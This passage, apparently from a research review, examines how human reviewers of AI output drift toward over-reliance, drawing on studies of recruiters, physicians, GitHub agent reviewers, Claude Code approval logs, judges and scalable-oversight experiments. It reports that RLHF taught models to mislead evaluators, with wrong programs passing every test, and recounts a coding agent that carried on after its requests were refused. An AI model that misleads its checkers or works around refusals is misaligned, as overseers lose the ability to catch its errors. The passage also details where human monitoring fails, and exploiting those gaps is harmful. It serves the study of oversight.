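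In one study, recruiters with a better AI did worse than those with a weaker one. According to Big Think's account of the study, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI were more alert and critical.

Under the checking rule, reviewers should spend less time when errors are rarer, so spending less time isn't a fault in itself. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend. It is also a little puzzling, because recruiters could have matched the better AI's accuracy by copying it every time. For the group with the weaker AI to be more accurate, its members must have added a good deal of their own judgment to the AI's advice, or some recruiters with the better AI must have overruled it in the wrong cases, or both.

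The main comparison is between groups, so it shows that the quality of an AI affects how much people check. The account includes only one change over time. Recruiters with the weaker AI got better during the task, both at working with the AI and in their own skills, while those with the better AI did not. This is a difference in learning, and showing growing complacency would require a different result, such as recruiters with the better AI spending less and less time on each résumé while the others' time stayed the same.

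The difference in learning fits Trattner's theory that checking claims is the main way people stay able to judge them. Previously, only simulations had supported the theory.

### Physicians given wrong classifications

The participants in these studies all had to detect single events, such as a malfunction or a hidden letter, but some AI mistakes show up only as a pattern across many cases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a pattern when they could see every outcome.

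In both of their experiments, doctors recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug, which helped both groups equally in the first experiment and neither group in the second.

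At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
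| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and their final ratings still agreed with the labels after 60 outcomes. As a result, many patients in the first experiment went without a drug that would have helped them. In the second experiment, most doctors came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

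By following the AI's labels, the doctors may have helped to hide the problem. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered (on average about 19 of 30, against 14 of 30 in the other group). A doctor who compared these totals without accounting for who had received the drug would have concluded that the AI was right.

That explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the doctor did. But the doctors would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and only about eight in the other. Vinas and colleagues point to research on causal illusions, in which people who often use a treatment and often see recovery come to credit the treatment. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more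 highly, with a correlation of 0.57 for "low sensitivity" patients. The causation could also run the other way, since doctors who believe in a drug will prescribe it more.

The doctors had some reason to trust the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Even if exactly 70% of each group had recovered, samples that small could not rule out a true difference in recovery rates of up to about 28 percentage points. A doctor who initially thought the classification was probably sound had not seen enough evidence to abandon it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, because the disease was invented and the doctors had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against.

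Their belief in the useless drug is much harder to excuse. By the end of the second experiment, a typical doctor had seen about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups had recovered at the same rate. With so few patients, chance could hide a benefit of perhaps 23 points, but not one close to 68.

These results may not be specific to AI. No group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version of the task that did not attribute the classification to an AI. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

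Vinas and colleagues report how often the doctors gave the drug over all 60 patients and what they believed at the end, so the results measure the level of over-reliance but not how it changed. The AI was wrong from the first patient onwards, so the doctors had no run of good results to make them complacent. Comparing the first 30 patients with the last 30 would show whether some doctors had begun to disregard the labels, and the data needed are openly available.

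## What records from deployed systems show about reviewers over time

Few experiments on reliance follow people for longer than a day. Software companies and courts keep records that cover months or years, which researchers can use to see whether reviewers' behavior keeps changing. But these records usually don't show which decisions were right.

### Code reviewers who approve more with experience

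The most direct evidence comes from people who review AI agents' code on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a program. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

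Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by how many each reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups. Their main result is that the approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the remaining reviews contained only comments.

Pooling reviews in this way can mislead. If busy reviewers approve more readily than others, and the later groups contain more of their reviews, the approval rate will rise even if no reviewer has changed. The study therefore also splits each reviewer's reviews into an earlier and a later half and compares the two. Approval rose by 6.7 percentage points, from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. This increase is the safer figure to quote, but the two results are roughly compatible, because a steady rise would make the gap between the first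 and last tenths nearly twice as large as the gap between the halves.

About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The study is good evidence about the average reviewer, but individual changes mean little because the median reviewer wrote just 17 reviews. One extra approval in either half would move that half's rate by about 12 points.

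The approval rate is also calculated per review, and a single pull request can go through several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has given one approval in three reviews, while one who comments once and then approves has given one in two. The rate would therefore rise if reviewers asked for fewer rounds of revision, even if they accepted the same share of pull requests. They might ask for fewer rounds because they had become less demanding or because the first drafts had improved.

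Reviewers also wrote less as they gained experience. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed nearly level wrote about as many as before.

Yet the median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited in a growing queue and then got a quicker review. That is possible, but GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading. Delay and approval were also almost uncorrelated (0.08, not statistically significant), so there is little sign that a backlog leads people to approve.

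### Better agents or less careful reviewers

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents are good. They may have been struggling with a growing workload. Or approval may have become a reflex, which the paper calls habituation. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely, mainly because comments declined. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely.

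This argument is weak. Under the checking rule, a rational reviewer does inspect less closely as the chance of error falls. Better code would also lead to fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer problems.

The agents may well have improved, since all four main ones received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they tested this explanation indirectly. If updates caused the rise in approval, approval should depend more on the date than on a reviewer's experience. They fitted a separate model to each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with later dates for only 46%.

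This is evidence against an improvement that reached every reviewer at the same time. But each person's experience increases with the date, and 17 reviews provide limited data for separating their effects. Teams may also learn to give an agent clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, in which case the code would improve as the reviewers gained experience, whatever the date.

Easier work does not obviously explain the rise either, because the median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same. But size is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a ten-line change to a login system can be harder to check than 500 lines of reformatting.

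In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers did not become more lenient about all code. But the rates would also diverge if agents improved, or if people gave agents the easy tasks and kept the hard ones for themselves.

The rise also differed between agents:

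| Agent | Reviewers | Approval in earlier half | Change in later half (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, Yu and colleagues found that approval rose by about nine or ten points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, though only Copilot's rise is clearly different from zero. They take the similar rises as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than any one agent. But very few people had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison, and all the agents could have improved together.

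Comparing each reviewer's earlier and later behavior also can't correct for people dropping out. The 400 reviewers were about a sixth of the 2,494 people in the full dataset, and each had to complete at least ten reviews to be included. Someone who found an agent's work poor could easily have stopped before that. If many did, the average rise among those who stayed is larger than it would have been for everyone who started.

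The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that people who keep reviewing agents' code approve more of it, but much weaker evidence that they let more bad code through.

### Claude Code users who stop approving each step

By default, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, have had to approve each command it runs and each file it changes, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

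Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts from when the agent starts until it stops.)

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A user who approves every step can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so she rarely needs to interrupt, while a user on auto-approve steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still overseeing the agent, and they may be using their time better than someone who reads every command.

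A less favourable reading fits the same numbers. Suppose people interrupt only when they are on auto-approve, and do so in a quarter of turns however experienced they are. If sessions are equally long, raising the share on auto-approve from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 10%. This is close to what Anthropic found, but no one would have become more watchful with experience, and step-by-step approval would have disappeared from another fifth of sessions. The news site The Decoder likewise reported that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

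Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors, so an interruption is evidence that someone was present, but not that they were checking the work. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone.

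Some of the difference between new and experienced users may have existed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may always have been more willing to use auto-approve. Anthropic also notes that everyone begins with manual approval, so some of the change may come from people setting up the product as they prefer.

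Data on Anthropic's own staff give some support to the favourable reading, that people sensibly intervene less as the agent improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the success rate depends on Claude's own judgement of which tasks succeeded.

Data from customers who build their own agents with Claude are less reassuring. Anthropic estimates that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are probably the hardest to check. The difference does not necessarily reflect carelessness, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

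### Permission prompts and a planted command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which means users were rejecting three prompts in 100 instead of seven.

The two figures do not follow the same people, so the difference between them may not reflect declining scrutiny. Many users had also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Such rules remove routine requests, so the remaining prompts should be more likely to deserve rejection. The agent may also have improved, which would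 have the opposite effect. The approval rates alone don't show how much each change mattered.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Anthropic thinks many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. So people are willing to refuse the agent. But they may reject a sound plan simply because they prefer another approach, and they are less likely to have that reason for rejecting a routine command.

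A test with a known wrong answer gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without putting anything at risk. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

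The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habit or fading attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, those who saw the command late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it isn't clear whether they had become less willing to refuse commands in general or worse at recognising dangerous ones.

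Testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. Even if their catch rate had stayed at 17%, they would have approved five in six. Working in a test environment instead of on their own projects may have made them less careful than usual, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. In the August post, it promotes an automated check that replaces most permission prompts in its own product, and it cites the testers' poor performance as one reason for the change. In the February post, it argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. Outsiders can't examine the underlying usage data.

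The two posts also describe users differently. In February, Anthropic presented experienced users as people who monitor the agent and step in when needed. In August, it suggested that many users approve by reflex. Both could be true, since a user may ignore individual prompts and still watch the overall work. But each description supports the conclusion that people should approve fewer steps by hand, so independent data would be especially useful.

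### The reasons developers give

Usage data can't show why someone clicked "approve", but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked developers directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 people who use coding agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Some attributed the change to the agent's record, with 31.8% saying they pay less attention after it has performed reliably. This is the change in belief that the rational model describes, although the survey doesn't show whether the agents were reliable enough to justify it.

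Others got used to the requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is closer to habit, because the person is responding to how familiar the prompts are, not how often the agent has been right. They might respond the same way to a different agent with the same prompts.

Time pressure can also reduce checking. One developer said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and described testing the result before shipping it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. These people may know that the agent could be wrong. In terms of the checking rule, checking has become more burdensome for them.

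Some interviewees also check less when the agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. This is reasonable if the restrictions work.

In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If this is accurate, developers could approve most requests and still review the few dangerous ones carefully. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt the developers' accounts, although the testers were different people with less at stake.

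The survey also suggests that both readings of Anthropic's usage data are partly right. Most respondents (69.2%) said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the same person may do all of these on different tasks.

Self-reports are limited here because people who have stopped paying attention may not notice that they have. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The study is more useful for the range of reasons it reports, which shows that someone can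 become less careful without coming to trust the agent more.

### Judges who relied on risk scores less

People can come to follow an algorithm less as they get used to it. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases, and that the score's influence faded with time.

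Stevenson and Doleac measured that influence by comparing defendants whose scores were just below and just above the cutoff for the recommendation. These defendants were very similar, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows that the recommendation itself made a difference. In the first two years, defendants just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The jump then shrank, and in most later periods it was not clearly different from zero.

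The share of recommendations that judges follow can change even if the score matters to them as much as ever, for example because they have become harsher towards everyone or have started to see more serious cases. The comparison at the cutoff largely removes the effect of such changes. It does not follow individual judges, though, so part of the decline could come from new judges replacing old ones.

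The simpler measure shows a trend in the same direction. Judges spared 45–50% of low-risk defendants from incarceration in the earlier years and 35–40% in the later ones. These figures cover 1998 to 2017, and the scoring tool changed in 2014.

Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations. The score may have got more attention when it was new and judges had recently been trained to use it. Or judges may have tried it and found that it didn't help.

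The score was a weak guide to who would reoffend. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the one who reoffended has the higher score only 57.9% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. A more complex model that they built with extra data reached only 59.1%. Judges therefore lost little accuracy by giving the score less weight. They are less likely to have learned this from experience, because such a weak signal is hard to judge case by case and nobody learns what a person in prison would have done outside.

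Judges also pursued goals that the score did not include. For example, they were more lenient towards defendants under 23, even though youth raises the risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the paper, also emphasises judges' discretion and their other goals. A judge who rejects a recommendation for these reasons may still agree with the score's estimate of risk.

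Something similar happened in Kentucky after a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) summarises Stevenson's study of more than a million cases there, which found that bail decisions changed significantly at first, but that the changes eroded as judges went back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, and that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016.

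The contrast with developers may have to do with which errors people see. Many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The public may blame a judge who follows a lenient recommendation that proves wrong. A developer may never hear about the flaws she approved, so her reliance can grow.

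Habit could also push the two groups in opposite directions. Judges were used to deciding without a score, while the easiest routine for a developer facing a permission prompt is to click "approve". If people come to do whatever takes the least effort, judges will follow the algorithm less over time and developers will follow it more. The two settings differ in too many ways for these records to show which difference matters most, but they do show that repeated use alone doesn't guarantee growing reliance.

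### What a log of approvals leaves out

The court records allow a measure of influence because the recommendation changes abruptly at a known score. An ordinary log of approvals has no such cutoff, so a fall in rejections is hard to interpret without knowing which approved items were wrong. If reviewers never reject good work,

rejection rate = share of work that is wrong × catch rate

Suppose that 10% of an agent's commands were bad and that users rejected 7% of all commands, every one of them bad. The catch rate was then 70%, and three bad commands in every 100 got through. If users now reject only 3%, the log would look the same whether the agent had improved or users had become less careful. If the agent has improved and users are just as careful as before, about 4.3% of commands are bad and 1.3 in every 100 get through. If the agent has not changed, the catch rate has fallen to 30%,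 and seven bad commands in every 100 get through.

Logs can also miss checks that happen elsewhere. A developer who approves every command without reading it may later go through the finished code line by line or run it in a test environment. From her permission log, she would appear to check nothing. Another developer may approve commands just as quickly and also skip the final review, because he assumes he would have noticed anything serious along the way.

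Even a logged rejection doesn't show whether the agent complied. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. He felt that it had found a way around his refusals. They would still appear in the log as successful interventions.

Researchers could learn more by linking approvals to later outcomes, such as bug reports or changes that a team had to undo. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers data on later defects alongside their own approval rates. Reviewers would then see some of the errors they had missed, and researchers could check whether reviewers become stricter afterwards. But the data would include only errors that someone eventually found, so a reviewer whose mistakes were never discovered would look as good as one who made none.

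## What this predicts for people who review AI work in scalable oversight

Approval logs rarely show which approvals were mistakes, but experiments on scalable oversight can, because the researchers know the right answers. Most of these experiments test whether AI help makes people better judges over a session or two, and few follow the same people for longer. But they measure how many errors people catch in work much like real reviewing. Together with the evidence on advice and monitoring, these results are a basis for predicting how reviewers are likely to change over months on the job.

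### Critiques that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. Labelers then listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, alone or with eight AI critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeler had deliberately hidden. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. When a model had written the summary, they found something to criticise 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with the critiques.

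When the labelers had AI help, they copied most of the flaws they reported from the AI, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the reported criticisms valid with help and 73% without it, so the copying did little harm. But the labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They had also been told to look for flaws, so they couldn't finish the job by approving the summary. A reviewer who can approve with one click may behave differently after getting used to good critiques.

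In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The critic caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code than the contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

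Contractors who started from the AI critic's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own reviews, but were no more complete than those. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they mainly filtered the critic's list. If so, a bug that the critic misses is unlikely to be found.

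### Debates and single advisers

In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers and supported them with quotations that software checked against the story. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People answered correctly in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% of the time without help.

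The researchers also read all 161 cases in which a judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't managed to draw out the evidence against the consultant's answer. Only 14% involved a judge who went along with a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. In the failed debates, the most common problem was that the model defending the right answer chose poor quotations (67%), and a quarter involved an inattentive judge. Since 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations, a judge's accuracy in a debate depends heavily on how well the honest side chooses its quotations.

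AI judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. In a smaller test with human judges, weaker debaters also led to worse verdicts.

### Models trained on people's approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model using human ratings. Developers collect ratings of the model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

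| Task | What the training rewarded | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human verdicts on similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot site | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests, like those people tend to write | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved more of the trained model's answers overall, although its accuracy barely improved.

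The trained model's work had become harder to check. Its programs were less readable, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and they used the full three minutes for both. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

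When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. But the result means that a reviewer's catch rate can fall sharply even when she works as hard as ever. Researchers who find a decline over several months therefore have to check whether the AI changed too.

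### Whether anyone has followed the same reviewers

None of these experiments was designed to measure drift. Khan and colleagues ran the study that came closest in length. Its 21 judges worked through batches of questions for about nine weeks and got no feedback after their initial training. Their accuracy in ordinary debates stayed between 86% and 92% from batch to batch. This is mildly reassuring, but the questions, models and prompts changed between batches. Half of the arguments also defended a wrong answer, so the judges never saw a long run of correct advice.

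In a more direct attempt from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Across all 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the raters 75.1%. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%), so the researchers concentrated on helping people with those.

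In the next wave, raters who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected were right on 73.3% of the hard sentences, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning, or with its stated confidence, did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

By the last wave, raters from the same pool were more practised and, without help, were right on 82.7% of the full set. The search results and passages no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together significantly reduced accuracy.

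This can look like growing over-reliance even when raters defer to the AI no more often. Suppose raters adopt the AI's verdict on three in ten hard sentences and use their own judgment on the rest, and the AI is right 60% of the time. Raters who would be right 70% of the time alone drop to 67%, while raters who would be right 80% of the time drop to 74%, which is twice the loss at the same rate of deference.

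The comparison between waves also tracks the pool of raters rather than individuals, and the weaker raters may have left. Raters slowed from about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave to an average of 13 in the last, which doesn't suggest that they had started clicking through without careful review. Part of the slowdown is probably due to the extra material that assisted raters had to read.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked repeatedly with AI teammates and could see how well they did. The teams' error rate on questions they answered jointly with the AIs fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Practice with feedback seems to have helped, but these AIs were right only 30% to 80% of the time, so the players had little reason to become complacent.

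The experiments that lasted longest used unreliable advisers, and the one with a fairly reliable AI didn't report results for individuals. None of them had people approve an agent's actions one by one. The claims below about drift in scalable oversight are therefore mostly inferred from other kinds of study.

### Ten thousand approvals

Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 items from an AI, 200 of which are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reviewers never reject a correct item.

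| | Careful reviewers | After a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 25% |
| Errors caught | 140 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 150 |
| Overall approval | 98.6% | 99.5% |

The number of missed errors rises by 150%, but the approval rate rises by less than one percentage point. If the reviewers also began rejecting about 90 sound items, the approval rate wouldn't change.

Rechecking a sample of approved work would help only a little in detecting the decline, because errors make up just 0.6% of approved items before it and 1.5% after it. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 approved items from each period and recognised every error would typically find about six errors from before the decline and 15 from after it, a difference only just larger than chance could plausibly produce.

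### When errors are rare

As an AI improves, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, even if fewer errors get through in total. They have good reason to check less, and the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, suggests that they would miss more even if they meant to check everything. The evidence for this effect is strong in visual search but indirect for people who read code or prose, because errors were common in all the experiments on AI-assisted judging. The catch rates in those experiments may therefore be higher than reviewers would achieve in a pipeline where one item in 50 is wrong.

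The prediction would be wrong if the same reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as the error rate fell from, say, 10% to 1%, without rejecting more sound work. It would also be doubtful if the share they caught fell only when the model's errors became subtler, because the cause would then not be rarity.

### When nobody reports the outcome

Reviewers who never learn which of their approvals were mistakes will probably come to rely on the AI that agrees with them most. The support for this is moderate, because experiments with dots and with speed-dating predictions found that people used agreement to decide how much to rely on advice, but only tested this within a single session. Nobody has shown that the reliance keeps growing over months.

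In critique pipelines, the AI and the reviewer may be especially likely to miss the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of labelers who later used it. An AI that learns from people's critiques may also learn to overlook what those people overlook. If it then doesn't mention a subtle flaw, that would seem to confirm the reviewer's own view that the work is sound.

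A lack of feedback might also lead some reviewers to reject sound work more often as an AI improves, although the experiments on rare targets gave mixed results.

It would count against the main prediction if reviewers who get no feedback still came to rely more on the more accurate of two AIs, even when the other AI agreed with them more often.

### When the queue is long

McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically took 50 minutes per item. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 items would take one full-time person more than four years. At three minutes each, the limit Wen and colleagues set for judging answers, it would take about three months. High volume therefore pushes reviewers toward the quicker kind of check, and the catch rate should fall as the time per item shrinks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept a model's output without proper checking when a task demands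 more than they can process.

The direct evidence that reviewers get worse over time is weak, although it is plausible that overloaded reviewers miss more. The evidence comes mainly from developers' own accounts, and the GitHub records showed little sign that a backlog leads people to approve.

A convincing test would randomly assign reviewers to long or short queues and compare the share of errors they catch. If both groups caught the same share, the prediction would be wrong. If the share fell during each day and recovered overnight, fatigue would be a more likely cause than a lasting change in how much reviewers relied on the AI.

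### When the explanation is persuasive

A persuasive explanation should make reviewers accept more of the AI's work, both right and wrong. This prediction has the most direct support. Besides the decline that Wen and colleagues measured, Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were right on about 85% of the hard sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% for unaided raters. But they also made more mistakes than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

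Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The experiments support a milder claim, because evaluators still rejected between 30% and 52% of the AI's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF.

These effects appear without any history of success. A reviewer who has found 50 explanations sound has some reason to read the next one less closely, so a long run of good explanations could make a bad one even more persuasive. None of the experiments covered here tested that combination. If reviewers caught as many well-argued errors after hundreds of sound explanations as they did at the start, persuasion would hinder them by a constant amount rather than cause drift.

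Debate should reduce the problem, and Khan and colleagues' results support this for judges who can't see the source and have to depend on the debaters. In Jain and colleagues' one-round debate, raters who saw the debate did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

### When the model changes without notice

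If an update makes an AI less reliable and nobody tells the reviewers, they will probably keep relying on it too much until they have seen enough new errors. This could take a long time. Suppose a reviewer has seen 20 errors in 1,000 items, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. If she gives old and new results equal weight, as in the Beta(1,1) model, she needs nearly 600 more items before her estimate reaches 5%, even if she notices every error. If she notices one in four, her estimate after 600 more items is only 2.2%.

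People don't usually give old results that much weight. In the house-search experiment, where participants could check the suggestions, they responded quickly to the system's latest performance. The trivia teams also adjusted when they had a cue, silencing their AI teammates up to 30% more often on topics that were hard for AIs. Reviewers will probably notice an update soon if it causes obvious failures, but much later if it causes subtle ones. The evidence for a long delay in noticing is therefore moderate for subtle failures and weak for obvious ones.

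An update can also do harm without changing the AI's accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF left the model wrong about as often but made its errors harder to catch. A release note listing only accuracy would have given reviewers no reason to check more carefully.

If the flight simulation's results also hold for AI review, reviewers will be least prepared for a change in an AI that has been stable for a long time.

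None of the oversight experiments secretly changed the AI's reliability partway through. The prediction that reviewers adjust only after a long delay would be wrong if, in such an experiment, they began catching a larger share of the AI's errors within a few dozen items of a drop in reliability, before anyone warned them.

### When reviewers would rely too little

Some of the same conditions can make reviewers reject good advice. For example, an AI critic seems unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong items and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 items with 200 errors, it raises 160 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. If 1,000 items were wrong, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be right.

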